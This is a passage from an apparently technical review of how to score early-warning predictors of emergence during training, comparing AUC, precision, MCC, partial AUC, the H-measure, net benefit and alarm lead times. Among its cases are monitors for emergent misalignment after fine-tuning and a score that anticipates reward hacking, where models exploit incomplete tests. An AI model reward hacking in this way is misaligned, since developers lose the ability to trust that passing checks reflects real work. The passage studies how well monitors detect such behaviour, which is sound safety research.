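The alarm rate, the share of all cases above the threshold, is smallest at high thresholds, so dividing by it gives extra weight to negatives near the top of the ranking. In the stray-negative ranking, swapping the top negative with the positive just below it raises average precision by 0.083. In the stray-positive ranking, moving the stray positive up one place raises average precision by 0.0076, about one-eleventh as much. Each swap raises the AUC by 1/60.

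Whether mistakes among the highest-scored cases matter more than other mistakes depends on how people will use the scores. McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUC for comparing methods before anyone knows how serious each kind of error will be, and for screening where missing a positive would be very harmful. They recommend the AUPRC when false alarms matter more, as when a laboratory can test only the most promising drug molecules.

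They also show that the AUPRC can favour groups where positives are more common. In one simulation, two groups had base rates of 5% and 1%, and a procedure repeatedly picked whichever random change to the ranking most improved the overall AUPRC. The AUC rose in the 5% group and fell in the 1% group. Choosing an early-warning predictor by its AUPRC could favour one that works mainly on common exploits.

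McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that recommended the AUPRC for rare positives. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only sources that do not make the claim. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, trace the advice to a passing remark in a paper by Davis and Goadrich. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, also see no reason to call the AUC misleading when events are rare, because the AUC was never meant to measure precision or costs.

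These replies do not remove Saito and Rehmsmeier's practical concern, because a developer who knows only that the AUC is 0.90 can't tell that most alarms will be false. McDermott and colleagues accept that this can be a problem for communicating results, but not for comparing models. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that the AUPRC is highest when cases are ranked by how much more likely their measurements are among positives than among negatives. The same ranking maximises the AUC, so the two metrics can disagree only about imperfect predictors. For comparing methods on sixteen cases, the AUC is the better default, but precision at a stated base rate is more useful for telling a developer what to expect.

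### Balanced accuracy and Matthews correlation

Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of negatives without an alarm:

balanced accuracy = (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate)/2.

Our predictor's balanced accuracy is (0.83 + 0.90)/2, or 0.87. An alarm that never goes off gets only 0.5, however rare emergence is. Balanced accuracy equals the AUC of the alarm when the alarm is treated as a score of 0 or 1. On these sixteen cases its standard error is about 0.09, so it is no more certain than the AUC of a full ranking.

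At a base rate of 2%, the balanced accuracy would still be 0.87, although six in seven alarms would be false. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which describes a competition to detect early cancer in the oesophagus, warns that balanced accuracy can overstate usefulness for this reason. Balanced accuracy also fixes how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm, although nobody chose that ratio. With six positives and ten negatives, one miss lowers balanced accuracy as much as 1.7 false alarms. At a base rate of 2%, one miss lowers it as much as 49 false alarms.

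The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between alarms and outcomes when we code both as 0 or 1:

MCC = (hits × correct silences − false alarms × misses)/√(alarms × silences × positives × negatives).

Our predictor has an MCC of (5 × 9 − 1 × 1)/√(6 × 10 × 6 × 10), or 0.73. At a base rate of 2%, it would be 0.32. Chicco and Jurman (2023) argue in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* that it should be the standard metric. One argument for it is that a high MCC requires a high hit rate, a low false-alarm rate, and that most alarms and most silences are right. In the simulations of *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024), the MCC and the AUC both clearly separated the two best models from the others, while several metrics that depend more on the base rate did not.

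However, the MCC requires a threshold and is undefined if the predictor raises no alarms. Van Calster and colleagues object that the MCC and balanced accuracy can give better scores to wrong probabilities at the thresholds that matter for decisions. They tested a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, using a 10% threshold for more extensive surgery. The model's probabilities were too low on average. Correcting them improved the Brier and logarithmic scores but made balanced accuracy and the MCC worse.

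### Partial AUC with ten negatives

The partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-alarm rate f. Dividing it by f gives the average hit rate over that range. Richardson and colleagues recommend it when the highest-scoring cases matter most. They simulated two classifiers with similar full AUCs, one of which was better at the top of the ranking. The partial AUC up to a 10% false-alarm rate distinguished them and, unlike the AUPRC, did not depend on the base rate.

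The simulated datasets had 10,000 cases each. But with only ten negatives, the part of the ROC curve up to a 10% false positive rate is a single strip, whose height is the share of positives that score above the highest-scoring negative. With six positives and no ties, that share can only be 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1.

| Highest false-alarm rate included | Negatives that affect the result | Possible values |
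|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 7 |
| 10% | 1 | 7 |
| 20% | 2 | 13 |
| 50% | 5 | 31 |
| 100% (full AUC) | 10 | 61 |

With m positives and n negatives, the partial AUC up to a false-positive rate of f can take mnf + 1 values if nf is a whole number. Each negative accounts for a strip 1/n wide under the ROC curve. With 10 or fewer negatives, limits of 10% and 1% on the false-positive rate both fall in the first strip, so they give the same average hit rate. A study needs at least 100 negatives for a 1% limit to cover one full strip.

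Our three rankings have average hit rates of 0, 0.83 and 0.50 over this range, although their AUCs are equal. A useless predictor places at least three positives above every negative 3.6% of the time, so a value of 0.50 is some evidence of skill. Researchers often report the partial AUC after the McClish correction,

½ × [1 + (partial AUC − f²/2)/(f − f²/2)],

which gives random scores an expected value of 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. It changes the seven values to a range from 0.47 to 1 but adds no information.

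Van Calster and colleagues also object to setting a fixed limit on the false-alarm rate, because the rate a decision-maker should accept depends on the base rate and the hit rate. With our predictor's hit rate, a false-alarm rate of 10% means one false alarm for every five hits in the test set, but about six false alarms for every hit at a base rate of 2%.

### Hand's objection and the H-measure

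Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argues that the AUC implies different error costs for different predictors. Let t be the cost of a false alarm and 1 − t the cost of a miss, and let π be the base rate. For each t, we choose the alarm threshold with the lowest average cost:

L(t) = lowest value of [(1 − t) × π × (1 − hit rate) + t × (1 − π) × false-alarm rate].

If we don't know the costs, we can average L(t) over a range of values of t. Hand shows that one weighting of these values gives an average of 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC), so a higher AUC means a lower average cost. But the weights come from the predictor's own distribution of scores. One predictor's AUC might mostly reflect its performance when a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, and another's its performance when a miss costs twenty times as much. Hand calls this nonsensical, because the relative cost of the errors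 is a property of the problem and not of the predictor.

The H-measure uses the same weights for every predictor. By default they are w(t) = 6t(1 − t), which is highest when the two errors cost the same. It compares the average cost with that of the better of two policies that need no predictor, never raising an alarm and always raising one:

H = 1 − ∫L(t)w(t)dt / ∫L₀(t)w(t)dt,

where L₀(t) is the smaller of (1 − t)π and t(1 − π). A perfect predictor gets 1.

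In the stray-negative ranking, the best policy for t below 6/7 is to raise alarms on the seven highest cases, which gives a loss of t/16 per case. Above 6/7, the best policy is to raise none, which gives a loss of 6(1 − t)/16 per case. The weighted average loss over t is 0.030, compared with 0.145 without a predictor, so H is 1 − 0.030/0.145, or 0.79.

| Ranking | AUC | H, test set | H, 2% base rate |
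|---|---|---|---|
| Stray negative | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Stray positive | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Overlap | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

In the test set, each of the two rankings with one stray case has a threshold that makes only one error, while every threshold in the overlap ranking makes at least three. The H-measure reflects this difference, unlike the AUC. At a base rate of 2%, the stray negative represents 29 false alarms, which the default weights penalize very heavily. A developer who considers a miss far worse than an inspection would find this penalty too large. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposes different default weights for classes of unequal size.

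Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's result depends on assuming that users always find the best threshold. If a user instead sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case, and all values of t are equally likely, the expected cost falls linearly as the AUC rises, and the weights on t are the same for every predictor. Flach and colleagues also point out that Hand's objection does not affect the AUC's usual meaning as the chance of ranking a random pair correctly.

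Picking thresholds at random is also unrealistic, but assuming the best threshold is particularly optimistic with only sixteen cases, where it gives even a useless predictor an apparent advantage. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) calls the assumptions behind Hand's weights arbitrary. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) offer a way to reconcile these positions by treating common metrics as expected costs under different ways of choosing thresholds. We should then pick the metric that matches what the user will know when setting the alarm. Hand's objection is therefore strongest when someone uses the AUC to decide which predictor will have the lower expected cost, and weakest when they only want to know whether a measurement carries information about emergence.

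### Net benefit

A developer who can estimate the costs does not need to average over them. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* credits Vickers and Elkin with introducing net benefit for this purpose in 2006. If t is the lowest chance of emergence at which acting is worthwhile, then

net benefit = hit rate × π − false-alarm rate × (1 − π) × t/(1 − t).

The result is in units of one hit per run. In the earlier example of a $10,000 inspection that could save $200,000, t is 5%, t/(1 − t) is 1/19 and a hit gains $190,000. Multiplying the net benefit by $190,000 gives the average gain per run:

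| Policy | Test set (37.5% positive) | 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect only after an alarm | $58,750 | $2,187 |
| Inspect every run | $65,000 | −$6,000 |
| Inspect no runs | $0 | $0 |

Exploits are so common in the test set that the developer does better by ignoring the predictor and inspecting everything. At a 2% exploit rate, the predictor is worth using even though most alarms are false, because an alarm has a 15% chance of being right and an inspection is justified above 5%. But across the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate, the result at 2% ranges from a loss of about $1,200 per run to a gain of about $3,100.

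A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of values of t, since people may weigh false alarms against missed events differently. It normally assumes that forecasts are probabilities and that a probability of at least t triggers an alarm. For raw scores, Van Calster and colleagues describe a related metric, expected cost, which uses the score threshold that minimizes that cost.

Finding that threshold takes many cases. Baygin and colleagues chose thresholds on 2,000 cases and tested them on another 2,000, weighting each miss as heavily as 20 false alarms. The threshold that minimised cost on the first set had a cost of 279.5 units per 1,000 cases on the second. One chosen to catch at least 95% of positives had a slightly lower cost of 274. The threshold with the best F1 score, a popular combination of precision and hit rate, had a cost of 473.5.

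### Moving from a balanced test set to rare events

We calculate the hit rate among positives only and the false-alarm rate among negatives only, so adding more negatives of the same kind changes neither rate on average. Any metric that depends only on these two rates at one or more thresholds, such as balanced accuracy, the AUC or the partial AUC, therefore keeps its expected value when the base rate changes.

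Precision, the MCC and net benefit also depend on the base rate, but we can recalculate them if a study reports both rates. Let h be the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and a = πh + (1 − π)f the share of runs with an alarm. Then

precision = πh/a,

MCC = (h − f) × √(π(1 − π)/(a(1 − a))).

| Metric | Test set | 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Precision | 0.83 | 0.15 |
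| MCC | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Net benefit at t = 5% | 0.309 | 0.012 |

Average precision and the H-measure need the whole ranking. Richardson and colleagues tried to correct the AUPRC for the base rate by subtracting it, dividing by it, or rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1. None of these worked, because the effect of the base rate depends on the shape of the curve. A published average precision can't be converted without more information.

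Medical researchers have the same problem when they recruit fixed numbers of patients and healthy controls. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) adapts net benefit to such studies. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* recommends reweighting the cases when a study deliberately includes extra positives.

All these conversions assume that positives and negatives will score as they did in the test. If the test negatives were unusually easy to tell from the positives, even the AUC will not hold for new cases.

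### Which metric answers which question

| Question | Metric | Least data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Do positives tend to score above negatives? | AUC | One case of each outcome to compute it; about 10 + 10 to show that a predictor with a true AUC of 0.9 beats chance |
| What share of alarms will be right? | Precision | Hit rate, false-alarm rate and the base rate in actual use; 175 negatives with no false alarm to show at least 0.5 at a 2% base rate |
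| Are the highest-scoring cases mostly positives? | Average precision | A full ranking, reweighted to the base rate in actual use |
| Does a fixed alarm separate the two outcomes? | Balanced accuracy | A threshold set in advance and one case of each outcome |
| How strongly do alarms and outcomes agree at this base rate? | MCC | One case of each outcome, with at least one alarm and one silence |
| How many positives can we catch with few false alarms? | Partial AUC | 10 negatives for a 10% limit, 100 for a 1% limit, and several times more for a stable result |
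| Which predictor is cheaper if the costs are uncertain? | H-measure | A full ranking, a base rate and an agreed weighting of costs |
| Is it worth acting on this alarm? | Net benefit | Hit rate, false-alarm rate, base rate and the relative cost of the two errors |

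## How are alarms scored for being both early and rarely false?

A good alarm goes off in most runs where the capability or exploit emerges, seldom goes off in other runs, and leaves enough time to act. The hit rate, false-alarm rate and lead time measure these qualities, but each is easy to improve if the others are ignored. An alarm that goes off at step 0 of every run has a perfect hit rate and the longest possible lead time, and one that never goes off has a false-alarm rate of zero. All three measures therefore have to come from the same threshold on the same runs.

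### Counting by run

With one alarm per run, a late alarm on a positive run is a miss, just like silence.

False alarms should be counted by run rather than by checkpoint, because a monitor has a new chance to be wrong at every checkpoint. If it has a 2% chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint and the errors are independent, a safe run with 13 checkpoints has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, and a safe run with 100 has an 87% chance.

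Average lead time depends on how researchers treat late alarms. If they average only over hits, a late alarm lowers the hit rate but does not change the average lead time, so readers need to see both figures.

### High AUCs with little or no warning

A predictor can have a high AUC even if it detects emergence only as it happens. Suppose we score each run by its highest measured exploit rate during training and define emergence as passing 10%. Every positive then scores above 10% and no negative does, so the AUC is 1. But an alarm set at 10% would go off only at emergence, with a lead time of zero.

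In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) trained small transformers on modular addition and tried to predict grokking. Ranking 22 runs by the largest overall size each network's weights reached gave an AUC of 0.98. They then set an alarm threshold on some seeds, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 50%, and applied it to runs with other seeds. No alarm went off, so the rule missed all four networks that grokked. The size of the weights probably reflects the weight decay setting, which strongly affects whether a network groks, but it did not show when grokking was about to start.

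By contrast, the paper's own measure had an AUC of only 0.41 when ranked the same way, but its alarms caught three of the four networks, with a median lead of about 270 steps.

This measure uses the probability that the network gives to the right answer on each of 100 training examples. A linear rule is fitted to the changes in these probabilities over a window of 500 steps. The residual is the part of the change that the rule cannot reproduce, and a sharp rise in the residual suggests that the network is reorganising.

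The main test used five runs that grokked and twelve that did not. The AUC was 0.93 (56 of 60 pairs), with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.00. The alarms were much less impressive:

| Alarm when the residual exceeds | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Median lead of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the run's baseline | 5/5 (100%) | 11/12 (92%) | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times the baseline, in two windows in a row | 4/5 (80%) | 6/12 (50%) | 1,068 steps |
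| 20 times the baseline | 2/5 (40%) | 3/12 (25%) | Not reported |

A ranking with an AUC of 0.93 cannot produce these alarms. If an ROC curve has a hit rate of 40% at a false-alarm rate of 25%, its area is at most 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.85. Most likely, the AUC calculation counts a high residual as correct even after grokking has begun, while the table counts only alarms raised before grokking begins as hits.

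Wang and colleagues chose the middle rule and reported exact 95% intervals of 28% to 99.5% for its hit rate and 21% to 79% for its false-alarm rate. The median lead falls from 1,068 steps to 574 when it includes grokking runs with late alarms. On sixteen other runs with different seeds, the same rule raised no alarms, although five of those networks grokked.

Scoring by checkpoint can also count an early warning as an error. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow examples, such as risky financial advice. They measured how far each model's internal activity had moved along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking. They used these seven numbers to predict how often the model would give misaligned answers to unrelated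 questions. They classed a checkpoint as dangerous if the measured rate of misaligned answers exceeded 6%.

On 468 checkpoints from 36 runs, the monitor had an AUC of 0.989. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 2.0%. But in the 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before the model crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in sixteen, and afterwards in four. The median lead was zero. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly as a low-compute way to decide which checkpoints need a full behavioural test.

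All five checkpoints scored as false positives came from runs that later became dangerous. Scoring by run instead counts them as early warnings, so the false-alarm rate is 0 of 12. A monitor with no checkpoint errors would have gone off exactly at emergence in every run, giving no advance warning.

A good AUC also does not guarantee that a threshold will keep working when the fine-tuning method changes. The researchers calibrated the monitor on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When they applied it to models with all weights fine-tuned, the AUC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints at the old threshold.

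### The same correlation with very different leads

Howe measured the lead time for each run on induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, a model with this ability predicts B when it next sees A. The precursor is a previous-token head, a component that attends to the previous token, which transformers usually form before the ability appears.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, changing only the seed. Induction counted as having emerged when repetition made the right token about 7.4 times as probable (2 nats) at two evaluations in a row. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when a score for the previous-token head reached 0.10, which happened before emergence in all 30 runs.

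For comparison, Howe tested an alarm based on the training loss. Howe chose its threshold with the outcomes already known, to give the alarm the best possible chance.

| Alarm based on | Rank correlation with time of emergence | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |

Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, with 1 meaning they are identical. Both alarms put the runs in nearly the same order as emergence did, but the loss alarm detected a change already in progress, and in one case it came 25 steps after emergence. Like the AUC, rank correlation does not change if every alarm is delayed by the same number of steps. An alarm exactly 50 steps before each emergence and one exactly 975 steps before would both have a correlation of 1.

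Howe had planned to compare the alarms by rank correlation alone, and reports that the precursor did not score highest on that measure. The paper now recommends always reporting correlation and lead together. The gradual improvement in copying before the sudden jump did not help predict when the jump would happen, since its correlation with emergence was −0.03.

The precursor also appears before the capability in public models, though these models don't show how much the lead time varies between runs. In OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, the precursor was present after one billion tokens of training but the capability was not.

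### Runs built so that the capability cannot form

Induction emerged in all 30 runs, so they can't be used to measure how often the alarm is false. Howe therefore trained 15 more networks in which induction would not emerge. Ten trained on the same language without repeated passages, so induction would not help. The other five had only one layer, which makes induction impossible. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15. None of these runs is censored, since more training would not produce the capability.

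However, the ten runs without repetition were easy negatives. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in them and cause false alarms, but its score never rose above 0.061. In that language, the current token is enough to predict the next one, so attending to earlier tokens does not improve a network's predictions.

Howe then designed a harder test, using a language in which the next token also depends on the previous one. A previous-token head is useful there even if the network never learns induction. With induction blocked, the precursor alarm went off in all ten runs, between steps 650 and 4,400.

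The fix was to raise the alarm only when two signals appeared at the same evaluation, the previous-token head and the early improvement in copying. Neither was reliable alone, as the copying signal also misfired briefly in two of the ten runs where induction did emerge. The combined alarm gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs of the new language or in the ten runs without repetition. In the new language, it came a median of 1,900 steps before induction emerged, and it ranked all ten emergence times correctly. Howe had specified this combination before running the test.

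The jump from 0 of 10 to 10 of 10 shows that the false-alarm rate depends strongly on the kind of negative. The original alarm fired falsely on 10 of the 33 negatives Howe built, or 30%, but that figure mainly reflects how many of the 33 used the harder language. Adding runs of one kind makes the rate for that kind more precise but provides little information about the rates for other kinds.

Howe encountered this problem earlier with grokking. One collection included networks that had learned much of the right structure but never generalised. No predictor could keep its false-alarm rate on that collection to 5%, because these near misses showed more apparent progress than the true positives did before emergence. In another collection, the predictor that best avoided false alarms gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs, but almost no warning after Howe changed the training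 method. It had avoided false alarms by relying on features that the change disrupted.

Nghiem and colleagues made false alarms harder to avoid by matching safe training runs to dangerous ones. They fine-tuned models on questions about extreme sports, using dangerous answers in some runs and harmless answers to the same questions in others. In two of the four models, harmless training moved the model's internal activity 65% and 72% as far as dangerous training did. The monitor still flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones.

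Researchers can build such runs only if they know what a capability depends on. For an exploit, the simplest method may be to fix the scoring flaw and train again, but retraining a frontier model is rarely affordable.

### Blind tests of a fixed rule

Howe next turned the alarm into a forecast that induction would emerge between 825 and 1,125 steps later. After fixing this rule, Howe scored it once on new runs with different settings. A third test used a revised rule:

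| Change from the original runs | Emergence inside the interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate, revised rule | 5 of 5 | None |

The rule had to be revised because the number of steps between alarm and emergence varied. Halving either the learning rate (the size of each update) or the batch size (the amount of data per update) more than doubled the gap. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to emergence, so the revised rule predicted emergence at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step number of the alarm.

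This interval is also much easier to hit. For an alarm at step 5,500, it is 1,375 steps wide, compared with 300 under the original rule. The first test also had a lenient pass mark. Howe required at least 7 of the 10 intervals to be correct, which a rule with a true success rate of 50% would achieve 17% of the time.

### What zero false alarms can prove

Howe describes the false-alarm rate as certified because the appropriate alarm, combined where necessary, was silent in all 33 blocked runs. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

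f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound:

| Negatives, all without a false alarm | The true rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 33 | 8.7% |
| 59 | 5.0% |

The three negatives in each of Howe's first two blind tests are therefore very weak evidence about the false-alarm rate. The twelve safe runs in the study by Nghiem and colleagues are consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 22% per run, although the published rate per checkpoint is 2.0%. The runs also all used the same dataset, so they are not fully independent.

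To show that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, a researcher needs 59 negative runs with no false alarms, or 93 with one. Even an alarm with a true rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 negative runs without a false alarm. Howe trained all 118 language-model runs on one consumer graphics card, so reaching 59 negatives would be feasible at that scale.

The bound also assumes that future negatives will resemble the tested ones. Howe's 33 runs come from a few designs, and the original alarm failed completely on one of them. The 8.7% bound applies to a similar mix of designs and does not cover a new kind of negative that triggers both signals.

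In the grokking experiments, Howe chose thresholds that kept the false-alarm rate at or below 5% and required at least five negatives on each side of every split. Howe added this minimum after a single negative had produced a meaningless threshold. With exactly five negatives, the rule allows no false alarms, but seeing none is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 45%.

The same calculation applies to the forecast intervals. Before the blind tests, Howe set the width of a 90% interval using 15 of the original runs, and the interval contained the time of emergence in all 15 others. The lower bound on the interval's true success rate is 0.05^(1/15), or 82%, so 15 runs are too few to confirm the intended 90%. For the blind tests, the lower bounds are 74% for 10 of 10, 61% for 9 of 10 and 55% for 5 of 5.

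A perfect 15 out of 15 was unsurprising. Howe used split-conformal calibration, which sets the width from the errors on the calibration runs. The standard version uses the error with rank (15 + 1) × 0.9 = 14.4, rounded up to 15, which is the largest of the 15 calibration errors. A new run then falls outside only if its error is larger than that. The largest error among all 30 runs is equally likely to be in either half, and if it is in the calibration half, all 15 new runs fall inside. A perfect score therefore has at least a 50% chance.

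### Lead times without false-alarm rates

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, reports much longer leads than Howe. Xu measured how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. In one task, SCAN, networks translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The measure rose before grokking in 11 of the 12 networks that grokked on this task. In the slowest, it rose at step 3,000 and grokking followed at step 115,000, a lead of 97% of the training before grokking.

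These leads come only from runs that grokked, so they do not show how often the signal would give a false alarm. Xu's alarm goes off only when the measure reaches ten times its starting level and passes a fixed minimum. In Xu's earlier experiments on arithmetic, the measure grew 30- to 50-fold even in networks that did not grok. Those runs would have met the tenfold condition, so only the fixed minimum could have prevented false alarms.

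Beigi and colleagues report that their score, PRIME, passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained reward hacking began near step 164. They count hacking as sustained when it appears in at least 25% of answers at two evaluations in a row. To compute PRIME, they ask the model about a fixed set of programs that pass the incomplete tests but fail the task. The score is the share of these programs for which the model's answers show that it can judge whether the program is correct, predict that the tests will accept it, and explain the loophole.

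The paper calls the threshold of 0.35 descriptive and says that the score still leads at nearby values. But it gives no false-alarm rate for that threshold, and a lower threshold would lengthen the lead. A useful baseline would be an alarm that goes off when the hacking rate itself reaches a lower level, such as 5%.

The 40 steps also come from curves averaged over runs, which can show a lead that no single run has. Suppose the score jumps to 0.8 and the hacking rate to 40%, both at step 120 in one run and both at step 160 in another. Neither run has a lead. But the average score reaches 0.4 at step 120, passing 0.35, while the average hacking rate is only 20% until step 160. The averaged curves therefore show a lead of 40 steps. PRIME's lead may still be real, but the leads of individual runs would be stronger evidence.

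Another result suggests that the PRIME score can help predict later hacking. Beigi and colleagues grouped 200 checkpoints by their current hacking rate and PRIME score. Among checkpoints with less than 5% hacking, the rate 20 steps later was 37% when the score was high and 5% when it was low. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so this is weaker evidence than 200 separate cases would be.

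It can also be unclear whether an alarm is false. When the researchers switched a hacking model to the complete tests, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its PRIME score stayed near 0.73. An alarm based on that score would count as false if this stage were judged alone. But when they restored the incomplete tests, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The alarm would therefore have correctly warned that hacking could return quickly, even though it wrongly predicted hacking under the complete tests.

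### Combining earliness and false alarms in one score

The value of a warning also depends on what the developer can do with it. Wang and colleagues halved the learning rate whenever their alarm went off, but this did not reliably speed up grokking, and one of ten networks failed to grok. Other fields give each alarm points based on when it occurs, so that a single total reflects both lead time and false alarms.

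The 2019 PhysioNet challenge, described in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020), rewarded early alarms and penalised false ones. Teams wrote programs that predicted every hour whether an intensive-care patient would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A correct prediction earned points from 12 hours before onset until 3 hours after it, and earned the most at 6 hours before. Predictions more than 12 hours early received a small penalty. The penalty for not predicting sepsis grew from 6 hours before onset. For patients who never developed sepsis, each hour of false alarm received a small penalty. The organisers scaled the total so that a program that never predicted sepsis scored 0 and the best possible program scored 1.

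According to *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* (2024), the largest reward was 1 point and the penalty for a false alarm was 0.05. In *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (2019), Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry proved that maximising a score of this type is the same as minimising a weighted count of wrong decisions. The weights therefore determine when an alarm is worthwhile. If a patient is either exactly 6 hours from sepsis or will never develop it, an alarm gains 1 point in the first case and loses 0.05 in the second. The alarm raises the expected score when the chance of sepsis exceeds 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%. With a penalty of 0.5, the chance would have to exceed 33%.

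Reyna and colleagues say that hospitals can choose other values to suit their priorities. The time-weighted score ranked programs much as the AUC did at the two hospital systems that supplied training data (rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.84), but not at a third that supplied none (0.05). Programs with high AUCs at the first two systems also tended to have high AUCs at the third (correlations of about 0.94), but their time-weighted scores at the third were unrelated to their scores at the first two. This is probably because their alarm thresholds did not suit the new patients, which the AUC does not measure.

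The software company Numenta built a similar score for detecting unusual events in data streams, such as a failing machine's temperature readings. Lavin and Ahmad (2015), in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, draw a window around each event and count only the first alarm inside it. With equal weights for hits and false alarms, an alarm at position y scores

2/(1 + e^(5y)) − 1,

where y runs from −1 at the start of the window to 0 at the end. An alarm at the start scores 0.99. The event is in the middle, where y is −0.5, so an alarm with no lead at all scores 0.85. This score therefore rewards early warning only slightly more than prompt detection.

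False alarms have a separate weight. In an example by Lavin and Ahmad, a detector raises one early alarm and three false ones. The early alarm adds 0.9999 points, and the false alarms subtract 2.8093 points before weighting. With the standard weight of 0.11, the total is 0.9999 − 0.11 × 2.8093, or 0.69. With a weight of 1, it would be −1.81. Later papers differ on the default weight. *Latent Neural Stochastic Differential Equations for Change Point Detection* (2022) uses 0.11, while *Anomaly Detection in Predictive Maintenance* (2021) gives the default as 1.

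Lavin and Ahmad offer two other sets of weights, which they call "somewhat arbitrary", for users who are especially concerned about false alarms or misses. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. A detector that produced random numbers scored 16.8 with the standard weights, 5.8 with the weights that penalize false alarms more, and 25.9 with those that penalize misses more. It scored above zero because the benchmark chose each detector's threshold on the same data it used for scoring. The detector from Etsy, an online marketplace, scored 35.7 with the standard weights, only 18.9 points more than the random detector.

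The choice of weight can also decide which alarm rule looks best. Suppose a developer gives the grokking alarms of Wang and colleagues one point for each hit and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm:

| Penalty per false alarm | 5 times baseline | 10 times, two windows | 20 times baseline | No alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **3.9** | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | **2.2** | 1.1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −2.7 | −0.2 | −0.1 | **0** |

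The best-scoring option is different for each penalty, and under the largest one the developer does best to ignore all three rules. If a study publishes only a total score, readers can't recalculate it for other penalties. *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* avoids this by also reporting the share of patients flagged, the false-positive rate and the median lead time of successful warnings.

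## How is a prediction of when emergence will occur scored?

A timing forecast gives the training step at which a capability or exploit will emerge, or spreads probability over many possible steps. Researchers can score it with methods from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Some of these scores depend only on the order of the predictions, as the AUC does. Others measure how many steps off the forecast was. All of them must account for runs that ended before emergence.

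### Times instead of labels

Suppose every run lasts 200 steps, and an exploit would emerge at step 190 in one run, 210 in another and 2,000 in a third. A yes-or-no label separates the first two runs, which are nearly alike, and groups the second with the third. If the runs lasted 3,000 steps, all three would be positive and we could not calculate an AUC.

Emergence times also let us compare positive runs with each other. If an exploit emerges in 15 of 16 runs, there are only 15 positive-negative pairs, and all of them involve the same negative. Ordering the runs by time adds 105 pairs of positives, for a total of 120. With six positives and ten negatives, the gain is smaller, from 60 pairs to 75.

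Here is an invented example with five runs:

| Run | Predicted step (median) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | Emergence at step 50 |
| B | 120 | Emergence at step 80 |
| C | 100 | Stopped after step 100 without emergence |
| D | 90 | Emergence at step 140 |
| E | 180 | Ended after step 200 without emergence |

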